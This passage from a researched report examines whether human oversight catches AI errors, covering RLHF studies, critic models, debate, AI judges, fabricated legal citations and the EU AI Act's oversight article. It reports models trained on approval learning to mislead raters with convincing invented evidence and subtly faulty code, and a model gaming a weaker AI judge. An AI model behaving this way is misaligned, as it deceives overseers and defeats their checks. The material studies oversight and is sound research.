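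| Task and reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong answers approved | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' real accuracy hardly changed, but the share of faulty programs that raters caught fell from about 70% to 52%. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

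Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, which raters easily noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Faulty programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of them. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

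Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, using the known answers and the full set of tests. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less. This suggests that the problem comes from rewarding what looks right to a hurried judge, rather than from this kind of training itself.

### Flaws in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software cut the texts so short that roughly 87% of questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model received none of the text. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only score arguments on whether they sounded good.

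They repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer language model and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Wen, the original paper's first author, told them that withholding the full text from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen it either, although those judges had other help in checking the arguments.

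The criticism is convincing. The reading results are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people, because developers don't normally train a model on questions it has no means of answering. The programming result holds up better, though the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that task or repeat the human study, and they accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

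Later work supports that claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the evaluators' top rating to more than 80%. RLHF also made misleading language more common, including unverified claims and statements that are literally true but deceptive. No one yet knows how large the effect is in commercial models trained with better data and more careful raters.

### Critics that point out faults

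Scalable oversight is the attempt to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Most proposals use AI to provide that help, which raises the question of how much the person still has to notice.

One proposal is to have a model critique the output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to do this for code. Contractors planted subtle errors in programs written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, knowing what a good critique should mention, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

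CriticGPT caught many more planted errors than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but they were often unfamiliar with a particular software library, and they made fewer comments. For naturally occurring errors, other contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

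The critic also reported many more imaginary or trivial problems than people did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote much more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and raised fewer false problems than the critic alone. But their reviews were no more thorough than the critic's. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so they had a good chance of missing any fault the critic overlooked.

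With a critic, the reviewer checks a few specific claims instead of searching the whole program for bugs. This is easier, but she still needs the attention and knowledge to tell a real bug from an invented one.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Still, some of the answers that raters had approved for training clearly had serious faults.

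### Evidence without a verdict

The way an assistant presents its help can also make raters less careful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having human raters.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ten versions of a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters.

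The researchers then gave raters different parts of the AI's work on those 280 sentences. When raters saw the search results and selected quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the overall gain disappeared, because they did even better where the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

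A combined method reached 91.3% total accuracy by using the AI's verdict for most sentences and the majority vote of raters with evidence for the 280 on which the AI was uncertain. This is one of the clearer successes in the field, since it beat using the AI's verdicts alone. But people judged only about 15% of the sentences, and the method depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors.

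By a later round, raters had practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were on their own.

### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

One possible remedy is to give reviewers more time and access to the internet. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Confirmation Bias*, presented at the AI conference AAAI. They hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up.

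Participants with the suggestions got 73% of the questions right, and those without got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone got 75% right. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had copied its answers.

When GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants grew more confident in it after seeing it, and more confident again after their research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Some participants said they took finding nothing to contradict the AI as support for its answer. For a layperson researching surgery, failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that there is none. The suggestions were little help, since experts thought only 39% of those for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction.

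Participants had some ability to tell when GPT-4's answer was wrong, as they moved less towards it in those cases. Because they all saw the answer before doing their research, the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors by researching first.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model could alone. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, against 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. This isn't proof, since harder questions may also take more messages, but the strategy would explain why people and the model did better together.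 Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest. Together they score 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%, which beats the model's 75%, even though the person never examines the model's reasoning and would catch none of its errors on questions beyond her knowledge.

### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a different method called debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who could never have found the flaw alone would recognise it when the opposing model pointed it out.

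Debate experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Early experiments with short debates about a text found no benefit, but later ones found a benefit when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. With a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen answer, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of single-adviser sessions.

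*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on obscure scientific topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Individual judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those with a single adviser did not improve (51.3% to 48.8%).

This result is weaker than it looks. The judges who saw a debate had started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only made them unsure enough to guess. There were only about 90 of these judges, so their true accuracy after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. A confidence-weighted vote among judges did better, at 65.3%, but letting them discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

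Two other experiments found no clear benefit. Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing AI arguments about each sentence, and the raters' accuracy did not change. In a preliminary study with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that an older model scored 75% alone, people who could chat with it scored 69%, and people who also saw an argument for each side scored 73%. Both experiments used a single round of arguments, so neither side could reply.

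How much an oversight method appears to help also depends on the adviser it is compared with. If an adviser is assigned a random answer, a judge who always trusts it is right only 50% of the time. Real assistants argue for the answer they have reached, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test using leading models in which any oversight method had helped human judges do better than they did with an adviser that argued for its own answer.

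Debate also takes sustained attention. Carro's judges read up to 600 words of argument for each question, and Rahman's spent about 11 minutes on each claim. A judge no longer has to find the fault herself, but she must follow both sides well enough to recognise which objection is decisive. If she skims, she may well choose whichever side sounds more confident.

### Automatic checks and AI feedback

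Developers can reply that training depends less on people than it once did. For mathematics and code, they often reward a model when its final answer matches a reference answer or its program passes tests. For other tasks, an AI judge can replace the human rater. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both human and AI feedback as common in current training, but notes that human labels are expensive and that models can learn to exploit AI labels.

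*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes such exploitation in an experiment at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. When the trained model also had to play a critic attacking the solutions, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and held up much longer. Rewarding correct final answers directly gave 77.3%. The critic needed a strict word limit, because in early trials it wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time.

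The researchers could see the decline only because they had the correct answers. No answer key exists for a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, so developers would have no simple way of knowing when to stop training.

Automatic checks therefore reduce the need for human raters most where correctness is easy to define, but people still have to choose or approve the tests. Because the automatic check used to train Wen's programming model consisted of two simple tests, the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests. People also have to write the AI judge's instructions and decide whether its verdicts are good enough. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows why this is hard: a false claim about earlier screening can sway AI judges even when they can inspect the evidence. Jain and colleagues argue that human preferences are the standard of correctness on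 questions of what people want, so developers have to keep asking people.

Seeing a model's suggestions first can distort raters' judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them after seeing labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Models graded against these labels scored higher, for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who tests an AI judge against people who have already seen its verdicts will therefore overestimate how often it is right.

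## Legal duties to check: lawyers' filings and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of the people in these experiments risked little by missing a fault. A lawyer who files invented cases risks being fined, being suspended or losing her client's case, and by signing the filing she tells the court that she looked into the law. Court filings therefore give some evidence on whether a legal duty makes people check.

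### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, the duty to check comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing or filing a document, a lawyer or self-represented party certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

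A lawyer can comply with the rule and still get the law wrong, but she must research the question first. The rule does not list the steps she must take. It still applies after filing, so she breaks it if she stands by an argument after learning that it has no basis.

### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel described how cases invented by a chatbot reached his court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel.

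Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". Its first answer supported his argument but cited no cases. He asked for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

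Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023, under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted his research.

Avianca's lawyers tried to look up the citations, and within two weeks they filed a reply naming seven decisions that they could not locate. Castel could not find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts of the fake decisions attached.

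One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", begins as a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese. It then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and thought reading just the opening passages would have exposed it.

On 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT. In June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

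#### Why they did not check

Schwartz testified that he had searched for the full Varghese decision and failed to find it. He supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access, and "just never thought it could be made up." LoDuca said it had never crossed his mind. Both accounts sound like the truth default, but Schwartz had a failed search, a warning from the other side and a court order to make him suspicious. Castel did not believe him and found that he had deliberately avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect. Lawyers facing sanctions also have a motive to say they acted innocently.

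LoDuca's first signature is better evidence on whether duties make people check. He knew that Schwartz had no experience of federal courts, and he was swearing to the document's contents, but he checked nothing. Avianca's lawyers did check, and their client stood to lose if the cases were real. Journal peer review has no opposing side with such a reason to check, which may be one reason why Zhao and colleagues found so many invented references surviving in research.

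Castel said the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had confessed soon after Avianca's reply. He therefore penalized them largely for what they did after someone else had found the fakes. Later courts have taken a similar view. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

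### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material. It held 116 cases when Willison (2025) discussed it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The later counts below come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and Vaquill, which sells legal data.

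| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Nearly all of these are decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. The database leaves out fakes that neither the opposing lawyers nor the judge noticed, so readers cannot use it to calculate what share of fakes courts catch.

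The total is still growing, but new cases seem to be slowing. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models, and doesn't regard hallucinations in court as a major problem.

Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin adds more cases to the database. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only 712 cases in late December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older cases since then, an increase of a third. If the third quarter is missing cases in the same proportion, its true figure is about 500, higher than the first quarter's.

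The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases of AI-hallucinated or false citations by 3 September this year (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*). His count reached 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Evidence on whether newer models invent fewer citations is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, inventing 6.57% of its citations. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so the test is weak evidence about the models lawyers use now.

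### Do penalties make lawyers check?

The publicity about Mata in 2023 did not stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, although Willison suspected at the time that it would protect many of them. Among the American entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill counted 4 decisions from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. Another 885 American entries involve people representing themselves.

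Lawyers also use AI much more than they did. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of recorded cases depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing a fake × share of those fakes that a court records

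If the pace up to October continued, there would be about 460 American cases involving lawyers in 2026, 2.2 times as many as in 2025. If lawyers filed twice as many AI-assisted documents and courts became a fifth better at catching fakes, the share of those documents containing a fake would have fallen by about 7%. If AI-assisted filings grew by only a fifth and courts caught fakes at the same rate, that share would have risen by more than 80%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so although the growth in cases shows that penalties have not solved the problem, it does not show that they have no effect. A fall in cases would not show that penalties work either, since better models could also cause it.

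The usual fine is too small to motivate much checking by itself. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. If one unchecked brief in 50 contains a fake and courts catch half of those, the expected fine for not checking is $30 per brief, far less than an hour of a lawyer's time costs.

The other consequences can be much worse. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a judge who imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use. Anyone who weighed these risks would check, but a lawyer who believes that her research tool cannot invent a case sees no reason to. According to AEI,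 an American think tank, the *Fletcher* opinion suggests that lawyers can no longer plead ignorance after so many news stories and training courses.

Even lawyers who have just been caught don't always check properly. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, describes lawyers for an American anti-pornography group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases unchanged. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Lawyers who corrected their filings properly attract no such attention, but these cases show that a specific warning and a real threat of punishment are sometimes not enough to make lawyers check properly.

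#### Another signature, or something to show

Some courts have made the duty to check more explicit. In November 2026 a federal appeals court required human review of every filing that uses AI, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule change requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

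Such a rule will probably add little if it only produces another signature. LoDuca signed two sworn documents without checking either, and would presumably have signed a third the same way. Castel's order to produce the decisions worked better because the excerpts he received were visibly absurd.

Software can also do the easiest part of the check, which is flagging cases that do not exist. The Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks works for, offers a free tool for looking up a citation and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. Finding out whether a real case supports the point still takes careful reading, and spotting an argument that harms the client takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the case. A duty to confirm that authorities exist could therefore remove the most embarrassing errors and leave the others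 in place.

Judges have also begun to admonish lawyers for failing to notice and report fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal report reposted by Currier. This extends the duty to people who already want to find faults. It offers less protection when neither side has a lawyer, or when both sides trust the same tool.

### When the court is the checker

In July 2025 two federal judges had to withdraw their own rulings. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order blocking a state law against diversity programmes. The original order named parties who were not in the case, among other errors.

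Both judges answered questions from Senator Chuck Grassley that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's office had used the AI search tool Perplexity. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual review. If so, nobody had done that review, and the cases do not show that a careful judge would have missed the errors.

A Georgia case from the same summer is closer to an ordinary miss. A trial judge signed an order that one side's lawyer had drafted, and it relied on cases that do not exist. The state's Court of Appeals threw the order out.

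Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so nobody could fine Neals or Wingate under it. In both of their cases, lawyers with something at stake again found the errors. Wingate afterwards required a second law clerk to review each draft independently. He also required printed copies of the cited cases to be attached, which a clerk can produce only by finding the cases.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness or marking exams, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market, must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer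 must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for its customers to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires those customers, whom the Act calls deployers, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

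These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus have postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties have therefore not been enforced yet, and nobody can say whether Article 14 makes people check AI output.

#### An overseer, or an overseer who catches faults

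Unlike many oversight rules, Article 14 addresses automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much. In the Pakistani trial, even physicians trained to evaluate AI output did worse when some of the advice was flawed.

The Act sets no minimum hit rate for human overseers and no limit on their false alarms, and it does not require deployers to test them. Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. A provider can meet both requirements without finding out how often overseers notice the system's errors.

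The physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. If a hospital assigned similar physicians to oversee a high-risk system, they would still have the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, and after training them, the hospital could show a regulator that it had complied.

Technical standards could fill this gap. A provider that follows the Act's official standards is legally presumed to comply. Delays in writing these standards were a main reason for the postponement. The European Commission asked the standards bodies to specify measures and procedures for human oversight, but did not set a catch rate in its request. The Commission can also publish guidelines, but a minimum catch rate in them would not be binding.

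### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. The policies depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and he argues that the evidence shows they mostly cannot.

If that is right, the overseer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. An agency that would struggle to defend using a faulty algorithm without human oversight can say that a person always has the final word. When the system harms someone, the blame tends to fall on the overseer, who could not have done the job, rather than on the vendor or the officials who chose the system.

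Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the agency's case.

His first premise fits most of the experiments on automation bias, though the Swedish screening trial, in which AI supported radiologists, shows that people and machines can also perform well together. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done if they couldn't cite a human overseer as a safeguard. Some would have dropped the system, but others might have run it without human oversight.

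Whether it is unfair to blame an overseer depends on whether they could have done the job. LoDuca could have looked up his citations in minutes, so it was reasonable to hold him responsible. Someone who approves hundreds of automated benefit decisions a day, with no access to the underlying files, can't check them in the same way. The AI Act partly answers this objection by aiming its fines for breaches of these duties at companies and other organisations. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer can still discipline the overseer.

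#### What the duty is good for

Defenders of oversight duties can answer that these duties are meant to settle who is responsible as well as to catch faults. Because LoDuca had signed the filing, Castel knew whom to question and could make the lawyers tell their client what they had done.

The law can also support appeals. Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, people can demand human intervention in certain important decisions made about them entirely by a machine, and can contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions. The reviewer of an appeal gets one case and a specific reason to doubt it, as Castel did when Avianca's lawyers wrote to him, and so doesn't have to stay vigilant through a long run of sound outputs. But appeals help only people who realise that something went wrong and have the time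 or money to object. A rejected job applicant may never learn that the software misread her CV.

Finally, regulators could make the duty testable. Article 14 uses the word "effectively", which a regulator could read as requiring evidence, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch. Green also wants this kind of evidence, but he would keep the system out of use until someone has it, while the Act lets a deployer start with a trained overseer whose hit rate is unknown.

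## Designing review that does not depend on constant attention

A regulator who wants to know whether overseers catch faults could plant errors for them to find, much as airports have tested baggage screeners with pictures of fake weapons since at least 2005. This is one of several ways to make review depend less on a person staying alert for hours. Each has drawbacks, and none works against every cause of missed faults.

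### Planted errors as practice

The airport method is called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If so, she checks the image again without the added picture; otherwise, staff examine the bag.

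Airports plant weapons in the hope of counteracting the prevalence effect by making targets less rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) summarises several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007. Adding common targets helped only if they resembled the rare ones. People found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

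Short bursts of common targets worked better. Participants searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Interspersed among these were ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a target, and participants were told after each bag whether they were right. They no longer missed a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Later experiments with airport screeners and with cytologists, who look for abnormal cells, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

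Chen and Howe tested a constant supply of planted targets instead. They compared it with the system an Australian breast-screening service uses, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the planted version, only one person did the first reading of each image, and the time saved went to extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students, looked for fuzzy disks that stood for tumours. They caught more of them than under double reading, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and participants were no better at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial of the method.

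Whether that counts as failure depends on the consequences of a false alarm. In breast screening, a false alarm frightens the patient and leads to more tests, while a referee who wrongly suspects a reference spends a minute looking it up. Airports also plant far fewer targets than the 44 to 50% in these experiments, so the results don't show that planting at airport rates makes screeners flag more readily.

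### Planted errors as measurement

The case for planting faults is stronger when the goal is to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted faults and also flag 14 real ones. If real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones, those 14 are about 70% of the real faults, so about 20 were present and reviewers missed six. Chance alone could put the number missed anywhere from about two to 13. The assumption of equal difficulty matters even more. If reviewers catch only half of the real faults, 28 were present and they missed 14.

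*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested how well screeners' detection of planted weapons predicts their detection of real ones. It used about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the tester in the airport's covert tests. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted weapons than of the real items in the covert tests. Planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are better, or whether a team is improving, but they overstate how well reviewers catch real errors.

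Planted weapons are probably easier to spot partly because many look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon fitted badly into the picture or because no terrorist would have put it there, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to a bag. Screeners could learn to spot the editing instead of the weapon. Likewise, an organisation that plants typing mistakes in AI output would learn little about whether its reviewers catch a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

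Judging individual reviewers takes many planted errors. The usual measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough indication. Decisions that affect someone's job need at least 0.8, which took 159 images. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 took 324 images, because average scores had passed 90% and screeners' scores differed less.

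If three in every 100 outputs contain a planted error, a reviewer would have to review more than 3,300 outputs to encounter 100 planted errors. Someone who approves an agent's commands all day could reach that number, but a journal referee never will. A journal could still pool its referees' results to measure its review process as a whole.

Organisations also have to keep the tests running. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, found that nearly 14% of airports sent in no planted-image results in 2013. At some airports, officials had switched the feature off because it was incompatible with new X-ray machines. When an outside contractor repeated covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, since small airports struggled to find testers the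 screeners would not recognise.

Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has only ever encountered planted weapons may relax when she learns that a suspicious object was not planted, even though it could then be real. For this reason, they also recommend covert tests. In AI review, someone must also remove every planted fault before the output is used, including those that reviewers missed.

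### Changing the feedback instead of the work

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) kept the work the same and changed the examples on which people got feedback. Their field experiment had 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Participants looked for blasts, a type of cancerous blood cell. Two thirds of the images were the work to be done, and participants got no feedback on them. Blasts made up 20% of these images. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for about half of the participants and 50% for the rest.

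Participants whose feedback matched the work missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in it and wrongly flagged about 10 to 15% of the other cells. Those with balanced feedback missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. They also saw blasts in 30% of all images instead of 20%, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts. It also doesn't show how well the method works when only one item in 100 is faulty.

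Some participants gave a probability instead of answering yes or no, which turned out to be very useful. When nine people answered yes or no and the majority decided, the group missed 28% of blasts with unbalanced feedback. Averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer, because a hesitant "40%" still counts for something in an average. The averages were too low, however. Epping and colleagues corrected them with the formula

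ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β come from the images with known answers. They corrected each person's estimates and then the group's average. After the second correction, the group missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of other cells.

The second correction adjusts the criterion arithmetically, so reviewers don't have to become more suspicious. Applying it to the group matters, because correcting individuals alone raised their misses to about 60%. An organisation could use the same idea by asking reviewers how likely an output is to be faulty, rather than whether to approve it, and then looking more closely at every output rated above a fairly low threshold. The correction requires a supply of items with known answers, and this experiment used nine people per item.

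### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some reviewers go along with a wrong answer because they have already seen it, a problem that has little to do with how rare errors are. Designs known as cognitive forcing interrupt this automatic acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which people see the case and make their own prediction before they see the AI's.

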